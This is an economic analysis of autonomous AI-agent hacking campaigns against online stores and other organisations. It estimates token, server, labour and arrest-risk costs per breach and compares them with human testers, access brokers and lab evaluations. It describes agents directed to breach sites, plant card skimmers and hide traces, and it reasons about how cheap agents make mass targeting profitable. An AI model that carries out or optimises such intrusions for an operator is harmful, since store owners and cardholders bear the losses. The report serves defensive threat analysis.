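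The example is good evidence that the agents could sometimes give up on an unpromising approach, find a better one and keep at it for hours. A simple scanner, which tests every site for the same list of known flaws, would probably have stopped at the main application. But Fagerland singled out this case from a campaign with more than 100 reported breaches, and Reuters wrote only that the agents *reported* using the flaw. The case is therefore weak evidence of how the agents usually worked.

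The weaknesses Antipov says the agents looked for in their routine work are familiar faults in how websites handle visitors' input, permissions and uploaded files. Unit 42 found much the same in its own case. Zorz reports that Unit 42 thinks AI had increased the volume and coverage of attacks without making them more complex. People had also done some of the preparation in that case, since one task came with shared passwords and other details about the target gathered in advance.

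Finding a subtle flaw in one company's control panel does not require inventing a new kind of attack, and an experienced tester might well have found it too. But a tester would rarely spend most of a day on each of 1,200 shops when nearly all of them would yield nothing. Nobody had people attack the same sites for comparison, so the campaign doesn't show whether the agents were better or worse than human intruders, but they were clearly cheap enough to keep running on targets that a person would have dropped.

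The $50 average is therefore a limited guide to the cost of breaching difficult targets. If only one breach in a hundred was as hard as Fagerland's example, an operator who wanted one that hard, and couldn't tell in advance which attempts would produce it, would have had to pay for the entire campaign, about $5,000.

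## Costs the estimate leaves out

The $5,000 covers only the tokens that the agents in Cairn used. Someone also had to set up the software, rent servers, open accounts with AI services and choose the stores. An operator who wants to make money from a foothold has more work to do after the agents finish.

An operator pays some of these costs once to be able to run a campaign (fixed costs) and others again with each further attempt (marginal costs). Preparation that costs $4,000 adds $40 per breach in a campaign with 100 breaches, but only $4 per breach if it serves for 1,000.

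### Software, servers and accounts

Cairn is free. slabb started a copy with four commands and no AI account, using stand-in workers that attack nothing. Preparing it for real attacks takes longer. According to Zorz, the attackers that Unit 42 studied ran a modified copy of Cairn with a pack of "skills" that the public version lacks. A skill is a set of written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Sela found 121 of them on the September operator's server, 78 of them for attacks. They belonged to Hermes, an agent the operator used to direct the rest of the campaign. Hermes can write and edit its own skills, so it is unclear how much of this library a person wrote. Once the library exists, using it on another store costs only the tokens needed to read it.

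Snorre Fagerland found that the October operator kept 14 panels, mostly on one hosting network. Ordinary rented servers would probably have been enough, because the language model runs on the AI company's machines. Nobody has published what the operator paid for them. If each panel had its own server, and each server cost $10 to $100 for the whole campaign, the total would be $140 to $1,400.

The operator may also have used AI that the panels don't show. In the September campaign, Sela could see the operator's OpenRouter balance, which showed $7,005.71 spent in four weeks. He estimates that the full seven weeks cost $12,000 to $18,000. That spending covers Cairn, Hermes and the vulnerability scanner Strix. Some of Cairn's attacks started from Strix reports. The operator's cost review gave an average of $25.46 per completed scan. At that price, scanning 1,200 stores in advance would cost about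 $30,500, six times Fagerland's estimate for the whole October campaign. There is no sign that the October operator did this, and the typical task mentions only a browser check, so the ledger below includes no such scans.

Some criminals avoid the token bill by using stolen AI accounts. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a report by the security company Bitsight on an autonomous hacking tool that criminals sell on forums and that runs on stolen keys. The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026) describes the theft of a single key from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Those credits would have covered the October token bill 120 times over if the thieves could have spent them on a similar model at list prices.

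### Choosing the stores

Screening stores for traffic and a working checkout is mostly a marginal cost, because every further attempt needs another suitable store.

If one candidate in ten passed the filter, the operator would have had to check 12,000 sites to find 1,200. At one minute of computer time per check, that would take 200 hours, or a weekend or two on a few cheap machines. At an assumed half a cent to five cents per check, including the traffic data, the list would cost $60 to $600.

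Screening saves the operator money. Without it, sending agents to all 12,000 sites at $5 each would cost $60,000, and most of that would be spent on shops that were fake, closed or too small to be worth robbing. The real pass rate is unknown, but screening would still save money if nine in ten candidates were usable, because a check costs only a few cents, compared with $5 for an attempt.

Some attacks require preparation for a particular target. Zorz reports that one task in the Unit 42 case came with the addresses of a semiconductor supplier's remote-access gateways, and with group names and shared passwords for several of its sites. Someone had to find or buy those details, which were of no use against anyone else. The October operator's filter did not require such knowledge of any individual store.

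### Fifty-five attempts at once

Successful projects took about 23 hours. If all 1,200 attempts had run that long, the agents would have worked a total of 27,600 hours. The campaign had been running for about three weeks, or 504 hours, when Reuters counted the sites. On average, about 55 attempts would therefore have been running at once, roughly four per panel.

The failed attempts may have been much shorter or longer. The September operator ran Strix 146 times for a total of 633 hours, or about 4.3 hours per run. If the 1,100 failed attempts in October were that short, about 14 attempts would have been running at once, one per panel. If each lasted 50 hours, close to the longest operations that Zorz describes, about 114 would have been running at once.

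A person working 40 hours a week has 120 hours in three weeks, enough for five attempts of 23 hours each. Working as many hours as the agents did would take 230 people. That figure somewhat overstates the number of people needed, because agents may spend much of their time waiting for servers, and an experienced intruder would give up on most stores early. But even someone who spent only two hours on each store would get through just 60 of the 1,200 in that time.

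People may also need more hours than agents for the same job. CraftedSignal's *Autonomous Agentic AI-Driven Enterprise Intrusion* (2026) summarizes a Unit 42 investigation of an intrusion into a large company's network that took AI agents less than 10 hours. A human red team, people who attack a client's systems as a test, would typically need about two weeks. The ratio may be quite different for a shop's website.

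Divided equally among 1,200 stores, the 120 hours come to six minutes each. That is far too little time to break in by hand, but plenty to start an agent and later check whether it succeeded. Unit 42 thinks one operator or a small team ran all the intrusion attempts it studied, which targeted 19 organizations within two weeks.

The September campaign gives some idea of how much work is still left to the human operator. Its operator typed 1,951 prompts to Hermes in 260 sessions, only a few per target. The prompts were short instructions, usually to launch an attack, take a general next step or use access the agents had gained. If each prompt took two to five minutes, including reading the reply, the total was 65 to 163 hours. The October operator seems to have typed much less, because a script gave the agents nearly identical tasks. For the three weeks of that campaign, a plausible low estimate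 is an hour a day, or 21 hours in total, and a cautious high estimate is full-time work, or 120 hours.

The cost of the operator's time depends on what they could earn elsewhere. An assumed rate of $10 an hour might be right for someone with few other prospects, but a competent programmer who could find legal work would want $50 or more. The rate also has to cover skill, because although Cairn supplies much of the skill needed to attack a website, the operator must still know how to run servers, write a screening script and tell a useful result from a worthless one.

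### From a foothold to money

Footholds lose value over time. A store may update its software, notice the intruder or move to another host, so the operator has to check them and sometimes regain access. The operator then has to search for card data or install a skimmer that stays unnoticed long enough to collect something. Many of the September operator's prompts concern this stage, including instructions to remove traces and questions about whether planted code would attract attention. The agents did most of the breaking in, but the operator still made decisions about what to do afterwards.

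The October agents carried out 100 breaches in three weeks, or nearly five a day. If each one needed two hours of the operator's time, that would be more than nine hours of work every day, and a single operator could easily fall behind. This may be one reason the main cluster collected access for later use, although the panels do not show what the operator planned.

Even before AI agents, automation could give criminals far more access than they could exploit. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) describes the 2016 breach of the taxi company Uber. Two criminals hired a programmer to write a script that tested leaked passwords, and it gave them more than 100,000 working logins. They ranked the organizations the logins belonged to by website popularity, with Uber at the top. By the time police arrested them, they had used only one set of logins besides Uber's.

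An operator can buy some of this work instead of doing it. The *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report 2025*, from the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, describes ready-made skimmer kits and increasingly professional support services that let criminals get more out of fraud with less effort. A kit is a fixed cost, since the same one can be used against many stores.

Selling or spending the cards also costs money. Middlemen take a share, and so does whoever launders the proceeds. These fees grow with the takings, not the number of attempts, so cheaper tokens don't reduce them. Assuming the two together take 20% to 50%, the fees on takings of $20,000 would be $4,000 to $10,000. The higher figure is twice the token bill.

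The risk of arrest is a cost even for an operator who is never caught. The expected cost is the chance of arrest multiplied by what the operator would lose. It is $100 if we assume a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $100,000, and $10,000 if we assume a one-in-50 chance of losing $500,000. The lower figure might apply to an operator in a country that rarely pursues crimes against foreigners. The risk probably rises with the number of victims, because each can call the police and may hold evidence.

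### A fuller ledger

The next table combines these costs for a campaign of 1,200 attempts and 100 breaches. Tokens for the attempts cost $5,000 in both cases, so the other items account for the entire difference.

| Item | Type | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens for 1,200 attempts | Marginal | $5,000 | $5,000 | Fagerland's estimate |
| Cairn | Fixed | $0 | $0 | Free software (slabb) |
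| Setting up | Fixed | $100 | $4,000 | Assumption: 10 hours at $10, or 80 at $50 |
| Servers | Marginal, in steps | $140 | $1,400 | 14 panels (Snorre); price assumed |
| Accounts with AI services | Marginal, in steps | $0 | $200 | Assumption: ten replacement accounts at $20 in the high case |
| Screening stores | Marginal | $60 | $600 | Assumption: 12,000 checks |
| Watching the agents | Marginal | $210 | $6,000 | Assumption: 21 hours at $10, or 120 at $50 |
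| **Cost up to the foothold** | | **$5,510** | **$17,200** | |
| Tokens to search 100 footholds | Marginal | $500 | $500 | Assumption: $5 each |
| Operator's work on footholds | Marginal | $250 | $10,000 | Assumption: 15 minutes each at $10 an hour, or 2 hours at $50 |
| Skimmer kit | Fixed | $0 | $2,000 | Kits are on sale (Recorded Future); price assumed |
| Risk of arrest | Rises with victims | $100 | $10,000 | Assumption |
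| **Total before fees** | | **$6,360** | **$39,700** | |

Getting a foothold costs about $55 per breach in the low case and $172 in the high case. Fagerland's $50 estimate therefore covers nearly all the costs of an operator who spends little and wants only access. Including the later work and the risk of arrest raises the range to $64 to $397 per breach. If one foothold in five leads to card data or a working skimmer, as the September campaign suggests, each successful breach costs about $320 to $2,000.

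The estimate excludes the fees. To cover its costs with fees included, the campaign would have to bring in about $8,000 in the low case, with fees at 20% of takings, and about $79,000 in the high case, with fees at 50%.

Tokens make up 86% of the total in the low case but 14% in the high case, where the operator's own time accounts for half. If token prices fell tenfold, the low total would drop from $6,360 to $1,410 and the high total from $39,700 to $34,750. An operator with a stolen key would pay $860 in the low case, less than $9 per breach. With tokens that cheap, the total depends mostly on how many hours the operator works, what those hours are worth and how likely arrest is. Nobody has measured any of these for the October operator.

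The ledger also shows why a campaign like this can grow easily. Excluding setup, each attempt up to the foothold costs about $4.50 in the low case and $11 in the high case. The operator's six minutes per store account for $5 of that $11, and a script that reports only the successes could save most of that time. The two hours of work on each foothold would be harder to automate, because the choices vary more between stores and a mistake can reveal the intruder. Agents may well take over this work too, since the September operator already left much of it to Hermes.

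### The price of an open panel

The operator saved perhaps two hours of work, worth $20 to $100 at the rates above, by leaving all 14 panels without a login. This put at risk footholds that had cost at least $5,500 to obtain.

Radar Digital reports that NorForge was working with Reuters to warn the victims and get the panels taken offline. A warned company can remove the intruder before any theft. If the warnings closed half of the footholds, the cost of each remaining one would double, to $110 in the low case and $344 in the high case. Other criminals could also have found the panels and used the same access without paying for tokens.

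Losing the panels would be a smaller problem for the operator than exposure, which is harder to repair, since an operator can replace a cheap server in minutes. Some of the panels stayed online during the investigation because their removal depended on the hosting companies. On one of the open panels, Fagerland found a task that included full administrator access to the attacker's own server for stolen data. A server like that can hold evidence of who ran the campaign, as well as the stolen data.

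Other attackers who use AI have made similar mistakes. Unit 42 reported on 3 September that basic security errors by attackers targeting organizations in Latin America let defenders disrupt their operations. To avoid such errors, an operator would need separate servers for separate tasks, regular checks for leaks and fewer shortcuts. These precautions take the operator's time, which is already the largest cost in the high case.

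## What comparable intrusions cost, by people and by AI agents

Fagerland's $50 figure covers the tokens used to gain one foothold, usually on an online store. Other published prices cover different things, such as a tester's report, a login to a company's internal network, or a single laboratory run. How comparable they are to the $50 depends mostly on whether they include failed attempts and on how far the intruder got.

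### Paying people to break in

In 2025, security firms commonly quoted between $5,000 and $30,000 to test one web application. The tokens for the whole October campaign cost about $5,000, the low end of that range. But a tester looks for as many weaknesses as possible, explains how to fix them and often comes back to check the repairs, while an intruder can stop at the first weakness that works.

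Wages are a closer comparison. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) puts a professional tester's cost at $60 an hour. At that rate, the 23 hours that a successful October project took would cost $1,380, compared with roughly $5 in tokens for an average attempt.

Not all criminals could earn a professional's wage elsewhere, so the next table values the operator's time at the $10 and $50 an hour assumed earlier. It shows the cost per foothold if one attempt in ten succeeds, whether a person or an agent makes it. The row for agents includes tokens, servers, setup and the operator's hours.

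| Who attacks the stores | Time worth $10 an hour | Time worth $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| A person, 23 hours per store | $2,300 | $11,500 |
| A person, 2 hours per store | $200 | $1,000 |
| AI agents with an operator | $55 | $172 |

Agents are about 40 to 70 times cheaper than a person who spends 23 hours on each store, but only four to six times cheaper than a person who spends two. Both ratios are much smaller than the ratio of $1,380 to $5 because they also count the pay or lost time of the agents' operator.

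The two-hour row probably understates what an intrusion by people costs. Two hours is enough to check a site for the most common faults, but not for the long trial and error that Fagerland saw. If only one two-hour attempt in fifty succeeded, each foothold would cost $1,000 to $5,000. Nobody has measured how often people succeed against stores like these, so the cost estimate for people could be wrong by a large factor.

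### Buying access from a broker

A criminal can also buy access that somebody else has already obtained. Initial access brokers advertise it on underground forums, often to ransomware gangs. For a 2025 report, the security company Rapid7 studied offers made on three forums in the second half of 2024. The average asking price was just over $2,700, and nearly 40% of the offers were priced between $500 and $1,000.

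The buyer pays only for successes, so these prices should be compared with the $50 per breach, not the $5 per attempt. Even the cheaper offers cost 10 to 20 times as much as an October foothold.

Brokers usually sell better access, however. It typically leads into a company's internal network, often with elevated privileges, whereas the October agents mostly gained control of public web servers. At $50 per foothold, $2,700 would pay for 54 footholds. If fewer than one in 54 led into an internal network, buying from a broker would be cheaper than repeating the campaign. If the operator's time and other costs were at the high end, each foothold would cost $172 and the threshold would be about one in 16.

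An access broker's asking price doesn't show what the intrusion cost. The broker sets the price by what the victim is worth to a buyer, and may have got in with a stolen password that cost a few dollars. Some access presumably sells for less than the asking price, or never sells.

### Tests of agents that report a bill

In controlled tests, researchers can see how much the agents cost to run and whether they succeeded. Two studies from December 2025 provide a baseline that predates the current models.

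In the first study, Lin, Jones and colleagues had ten professional testers and several AI agents search a live university network of about 8,000 machines for weaknesses, with permission. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten people. It found nine valid weaknesses, and 82% of its reports were correct. It raised more false alarms than the people did and had trouble with tasks that needed a graphical interface.

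The cheaper version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a human tester. The October agents cost 22 cents an hour if their $5 is spread over 23 hours. If failed attempts ended after about four hours, as the September operator's scans did, the average attempt was much shorter and the rate was about 85 cents. ARTEMIS was 20 to 80 times as expensive per hour, but it ran on leading models of 2025 and could use several agents at once. The study gives no cost per breach, and many of the weaknesses that testers report would not give an intruder control of anything.

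The second study, Anthropic's *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (2025), does make it possible to calculate a cost per success. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold and move money. Anthropic's researchers first tested ten models in simulation on 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited. Together, the models produced working attacks on 207 of the contracts, or 51%.

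They then tried 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. One pass with OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, and found two that an attacker could have robbed. The formula used for the October estimate gives

$1.22 ÷ (2 ÷ 2,849) ≈ $1,738 per success.

Each attempt cost $1.22, about a quarter of Fagerland's $5, but each success cost 35 times his $50 because only about one attempt in 1,400 worked. At October's success rate, a success would have cost about $12. Part of the gap arises because a contract counted as a success only if the agent could take money from it, while a store counted as soon as the agents controlled a server. The two contracts that counted would have yielded $3,694 in total, barely more than the search cost.

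### The UK institute's simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has published the cost of running them on both small puzzles and whole networks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved one difficult puzzle, decoding a compiled program, in 10 minutes and 22 seconds for $1.73, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The model solved 71.4% of the institute's hardest set of such puzzles on average. Every puzzle has a solution, but an intruder probing a well-kept store may find no way in, so $1.73 is closer to the cost of one step in a break-in than to the cost of a breach.

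The institute also built simulated company networks, in which a model has to get from one system to the next. On one of these, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in three, gentic.news reports. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the same network, which would cost $1,200 at $60 an hour.

By December 2026, two OpenAI models had compromised the institute's hardest simulated network without human help, succeeding in every run they completed, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The builders had hardened this network and had not planted a way in. The median cost with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded on this network.

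The test conditions made the task easier and cheaper in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, which a criminal using OpenAI's service could not do. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. Live stores have defenders, although many small stores may not notice an intruder for weeks.

In other ways the task was harder than October's, because taking over a hardened company network is a much larger job than getting a foothold on a public website. For the work involved, $168 for the takeover is arguably cheaper than $50 for the foothold. The $168 is also less than a tenth of the average broker's asking price, which is the closer comparison because both are for access inside a network.

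At $168 per attempt, though, the model would have been too expensive for the October operator, because a model that costs more than $50 per attempt cannot bring the cost per breach down to $50. Attacking 1,200 stores at $168 each would have cost about $200,000, although attacking an ordinary store would probably take fewer tokens than attacking the institute's network.

### Gambit's September case

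The case that led Fagerland to Cairn is also the closest match to his. Sela describes an operator who attacked online retailers, gave instructions in Chinese and ran Cairn on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The evidence on cost is better than for the October campaign because Sela had the operator's spending records.

The $25 price in many headlines is the average for one scan. The 101 completed Strix scans in the operator's cost review cost between $3.13 and $79.31 each. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* that Strix ran first on GLM 5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and later on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

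The 101 scans cost about $2,570 in total. Even if they all ran in the first four weeks, they would account for little more than a third of the $7,006 the operator had spent by 25 August. Much of the rest probably went on Hermes, the agent that directed the campaign, because it ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which is far more expensive than the models Strix and Cairn used.

The $7,006 works out at $250 a day. Over the next three weeks, the number of model calls per day in the logs was about twice as high. At the same cost per call, those weeks would have added $10,500, for a total of $17,500, near the top of Sela's range of $12,000 to $18,000. The total could be near the bottom of the range if the later calls were cheaper, which is plausible because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came out on 10 September.

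Sela's figures also allow an estimate of the cost per breach. Subtracting the first four weeks leaves $5,000 to $11,000 for the last three, or $240 to $520 a day. At that pace, the six days in which the operator launched 105 projects and compromised at least 27 companies cost about $1,400 to $3,100. (Reuters, in the version that Claims Journal carried, gives 25 companies.)

| | September, six days | October, about three weeks |
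|---|---|---|
| Cost per project | $14 to $30 | $4 to $5 |
| Breaches per project | 26% | 8% to 10% |
| Cost per breach | $53 to $116 | $42 to $60 |

The September operator spent three to seven times as much on each project and had about three times the success rate, so the cost per breach was similar. The extra money paid for preliminary scans and for Hermes, which a person steered. This is the best available support for the size of Fagerland's estimate, because it rests on a real account balance and a different investigator's evidence.

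The check is imperfect. Hermes also attacked companies directly, so some of the 27 may not have come from the 105 projects. The operator had deleted 57 of those projects before Gambit could examine them. Some of the breaches may have been less serious than a web shell on a store's server, and others were much more serious. In one completed project, the agents began with a faulty login form, took full control of the store's server and then moved to a second server that ran the company's blog.

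The campaign may also have achieved more than Sela's interim report could establish. Sela counted skimmers at five companies, but Constantin reports that Gambit confirmed them at 19 named victims and found them on more than 100 other websites. If Constantin's figures are right, the earlier guess that one in five compromised companies yields card data or a skimmer is too low. If the 27 companies and 100 other sites are counted as separate victims, the whole campaign cost $94 to $142 per victim.

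The operator took at least 600,000 unexpired card numbers from just two companies. The full token bill works out to two to three cents per card. This average is very uneven, because nearly all the other companies the operator paid to attack yielded none of these cards.

### A bill with a token count

Fagerland had neither a bill nor a token count, but SOCRadar obtained both for the same model when it investigated the November attacks on payment providers.

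Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Payment Cards From Three Payment Processors*, reports that 24 Strix runs on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $75.77 through OpenRouter, or $3.16 each. Strix used 7.44 billion tokens over 28 runs, the last four of which were on another model. That is about 266 million tokens per run, close to the 270 million that $5 was estimated to buy in October.

If all the runs used similar numbers of tokens, this operator paid about 1.2 cents per million tokens, compared with the 1.8 cents estimated from list prices for an agent running around the clock. At 1.2 cents, $5 would buy roughly 420 million tokens. An October attempt that used 270 million would have cost $3.20 instead of $5, and each breach would have cost $32. The most likely reasons for the lower price are that more of the tokens were cached or that OpenRouter sent some requests to a cheaper host.

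Strix made a little over 40,000 tool calls, so it used about 180,000 tokens per call on average, which also confirms how much an agent rereads.

The widely quoted "$3 per target" is again the price of a scan. SOCRadar thinks, with medium confidence, that Cairn agents stole the data afterwards, and the $75.77 doesn't include their cost. At $3.16 each, all 28 scans would have cost $88, or $29 for each of the three providers that lost card data. Tom's Guide's *Hackers spent just $200 using AI* puts the cost of the AI tools at less than $250, which would be at most $83 per theft.

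Either figure is remarkably low for hundreds of thousands of cards, but the operator had chosen the targets carefully. According to ThreatRoundup, the operator first screened 188 merchants' sites to find which companies processed their customers' full card details. This produced a list of 26 businesses, any of which might hold card details from many stores. The October operator attacked the stores themselves, so a successful intrusion would normally expose only one store's customers.

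The November operator also had costs outside the AI bill. The operator sent traffic through a pool of 3,537 proxies, intermediate machines that hide where a request comes from, and generated about 130 million username and password combinations. The surviving logs contain no successful login with any of them. Some of the proxies may have been free, and generating the combinations takes little computing, so these costs could be anywhere from trivial to several times the price of the tokens.

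### Unit 42's 25 operations

Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes a campaign with a different purpose. Unit 42 believes, with moderate confidence, that the attackers were gathering intelligence for Chinese interests. Zorz lists seven targeted organizations in the supply chain for chips and advanced manufacturing, three in defense or defense policy, and four in human rights and civil society.

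In August and September, the attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organizations and succeeded at 10 of them. The operations lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours each. Thirteen used GLM 5.2, eight used DeepSeek V4 Flash and four used the more capable DeepSeek V4 Pro. Zorz does not report what the operations cost.

The September case allows a guess at the total cost because its Strix scans also ran on GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Suppose the 17 operations on those models each cost between $25, the average for a scan, and $79, the most expensive scan, and the eight on V4 Flash each cost $7.50, as an October attempt would have on that model. The total would be about $500 to $1,400, or $50 to $140 for each of the 10 organizations.

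That is a rough guess, because Cairn and Strix work differently and a 50-hour operation could cost far more than any of the scans. Still, the guess would have to be far too low for the token cost per organization to reach the thousands, where brokers' average prices are. Entering a chip supplier or a defense group with an ordinary weakness seems to cost about as much in tokens as entering a shop with one.

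People's work makes up more of the true cost here than in October, because someone had to customize Cairn and gather the passwords in advance. The attackers also spread their fixed costs over only about 19 organizations. If one person spent two weeks preparing the campaign at $50 an hour, that would add $4,000, or $400 per successful target, which is several times the estimated token cost.

### Cases with hours but no bill

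For several other intrusions, investigators have published how long the agents worked but not what they cost. The fullest account concerns universities in East Asia that an operator attacked with Cairn from 8 September. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zeljka Zorz, 2026) follows Amazon's reconstruction of the attack. At one university, the agents worked on a badly protected database server for about 16 hours without success. They then collected about 80 real usernames from public pages and spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 username and password combinations, which also failed.

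The agents then found a previously unreported flaw in a medical imaging program on the same network. They went from mapping the program to writing files on its server in about 11 minutes. The human operator had given them a list of addresses and a one-line goal, and later stepped in for one session to direct them into a second university.

At the October campaign's rate of 22 to 85 cents an hour, the 22 hours of failed attempts would have cost $5 to $19, though it is not known which model these agents used. A person paid $60 an hour would have earned $1,320 in that time, and would most likely have stopped before finding the flaw. This is the clearest example of a low hourly rate making a long search affordable. The 11 minutes that worked would have cost little at either rate, but they came only after those 22 hours.

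The ransomware attack that Cruz and colleagues investigated is at the expensive end. The attacker told them during negotiations that frontier models and software made for attacks had done the work. Unit 42 compared the attack to about two weeks of work by several red teams. At $60 an hour, one team of three working full-time would cost $14,400 over that period, and several teams would cost a multiple of that. The attacker's own AI bill is unknown. If it resembled the UK institute's $168, it would be about 1% of one team's wages, but the institute's network, unlike a live company's, had no defenders.

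Reuters also mentions Russian-speaking extortionists who used the coding tool Cursor to break into seven organizations, a case that Gambit reported in August. It doesn't give a cost or the number of organizations they tried and failed to break into.

Failures are often missing from field cases more generally, because campaigns that break into many companies attract more attention than campaigns that do not. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* covers a less successful campaign, whose operator tried more than 400 targets. Unit 42 could confirm success at only three. If those attempts had cost $5 each, a confirmed breach would have cost about $670 or more. The agents and targets may have been quite different from October's, but the example shows how much a lower success rate alone can raise the cost per breach.

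### The prices side by side

The table gives each price in its original unit, where there is one, and marks estimates. Only the October and September campaigns share both the same kind of target and the same definition of cost.

| Source | Target | Unit of cost | Price | Success rate | Main difference from the October campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fagerland, in Claims Journal | Online stores | Tokens per breach | $50 | About 10% of attempts | (The campaign itself) |
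| Testing firms, 2025 | One web application | Fee per test | $5,000 to $30,000 | Does not apply | Full report, with permission |
| Lin and colleagues | University network | Hour of a professional's time | $60 | No rate per breach | Finds weaknesses without exploiting a store |
| Lin and colleagues | University network | Hour of the ARTEMIS agent | $18 | 82% of reports valid | Older, more expensive models |
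| Rapid7 | Company networks | Asking price for access | $2,700 on average | Buyer pays for successes only | Deeper access; includes the seller's profit |
| Anthropic | Smart contracts with no known flaws | Tokens per success | $1,738 | 2 of 2,849 | Success means taking money, in simulation |
| UK AI Security Institute | Hardened simulated network | Median per completed run | $168 | All completed runs | Safeguards off, no defenders, extra starting access |
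| Sela | Online retailers | Tokens per scan | $25.46 | Does not apply | A scan is not a breach |
| Sela | Online retailers | Tokens per breached company | $53 to $116 (estimate) | 27 companies from 105 projects | Scans first, and more human steering |
| Faisal | Payment providers | Tokens per scan | $3.16 | 3 of 26 lost card data | Hand-picked targets; price excludes the theft |
| Zorz | Chip, defense and civic organizations | Tokens per breached organization | $50 to $140 (estimate) | 10 of at least 19 | Intelligence gathering, with preparation by people |
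| Zeljka Zorz | Universities | None published | Unknown | At least two universities entered | A previously unknown flaw, after 22 hours of failure |

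## Which targets become worth attacking at this price

An attempt is profitable on average when the success rate multiplied by the value of a breach is more than the attempt costs. The break-even value of a breach is therefore the cost per breach, which was $50 for the October agents ($5 per attempt, with one in ten succeeding). If a person got into the same stores just as often but spent $2,000 worth of time on each attempt (about 33 hours at a professional tester's $60 an hour), a breach would have to earn $20,000 to break even. At a store where a breach earns $1,000, the agents' operator would make an average of $95 per attempt ($100 in expected earnings, less the $5 cost), while the person would lose $1,900.

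This assumes that a breach turns into money by itself. If it takes further work, the operator has to add the cost of that work, but only for the attempts that succeed:

break-even value = (cost per attempt ÷ success rate) + cost of turning one breach into money

The table shows the break-even value at a 10% success rate.

| Cost per attempt | No further cost | $100 more per breach | $1,000 more per breach |
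|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $5 | $105 | $1,005 |
| $5 | $50 | $150 | $1,050 |
| $2,000 | $20,000 | $20,100 | $21,000 |

Two hours of work at $50 an hour adds $100 to the cost of each breach. This triples the agents' break-even value, from $50 to $150, but barely changes the person's. Cutting the cost per attempt to 50 cents would lower the agents' break-even value only to $105, and free tokens would lower it only to $100.

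### Why most people escaped targeted attacks

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley used attackers' costs to explain why so few internet users came to harm when so many ignored basic precautions. Some attacks are scalable, meaning that their cost hardly grows with the number of targets. For example, sending ten million spam messages costs a criminal little more than sending five million, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*. Other attacks need effort for each target, so attacking twice as many people costs twice as much.

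An attacker's reward is the number of targets, times the share who fall for the attack, times the average value of each victim. Herley's example is a spam campaign that sent 350 million messages and earned about $2,800. That money would pay for an hour of minimum-wage work on each of 386 people. To earn as much as the spammer from those 386 people, an attacker would have to succeed with a far larger share of them or take far more from each victim.

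Higher success rates alone can't close a gap that large. In one experiment that Herley cites, personalized phishing messages fooled 72% of recipients, only 4.5 times the 16% fooled by generic ones. The targeted attacker therefore has to pick victims who are worth much more than average. That works only if a few targets hold most of the value and an outsider can tell which ones they are. Wealth is concentrated this way. By Herley's figures, fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average. But this concentration also means that a targeted attacker should ignore nearly everyone, and Herley thinks this protected many people with poor security.

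In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Herley and Dinei Florêncio give the example of a bank customer whose password is their dog's name. An attacker who learned the name might get into that account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts it opened were worth.

Choosing the right targets is hard when good ones are rare. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, showed that as viable targets become scarcer, the share of them that a criminal can profitably attack drops sharply. (A target is viable if the attacker can get in and make money from it.) A later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, gives a rule for how good the attacker's information has to be:

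how much more common a telltale feature must be among viable targets = share of attacks that must pay ÷ share of targets that are viable

If one target in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to make money, the attacker has to find features that are about 500 times more common among viable targets than among the rest. Few visible features are that informative. For comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times more common among women with breast cancer than among women without it, according to the article.

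### What cheap agents change

AI agents do not make an attack scalable in Herley's sense, because attacking twice as many stores takes about twice as many tokens. The $2,800 from the spam example would pay for 560 attempts at $5 each, not many more than the 386 people an attacker could reach at minimum wage. But the money now buys more work per attempt. An hour of unskilled effort would rarely get anyone into a store's server, while the October agents could keep probing a site competently for most of a day.

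Attacking everyone at $5 an attempt is still too expensive. A person with little more than an email account and a social media profile is rarely worth $50 to a thief. An online store is worth much more because thousands of customers may type their card numbers into it.

Choosing targets well also matters less when attempts are cheap. If a success earns $20,000, a person who spends $2,000 per attempt breaks even when one attempt in ten succeeds, while at $5 per attempt one in 4,000 is enough. If one site in 1,000 is viable, the person spending $2,000 has to find features 100 times more common among the viable sites, by the rule above. The agents' operator, spending $5, could pick sites at random and still make $15 per attempt on average.

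Herley's targeted attacker had to tell from outside which victims were rich, but an operator with agents can break in to find out. This is an advantage when a few companies hold most of the card data, as in the September campaign, where two companies accounted for at least 600,000 stolen card numbers.

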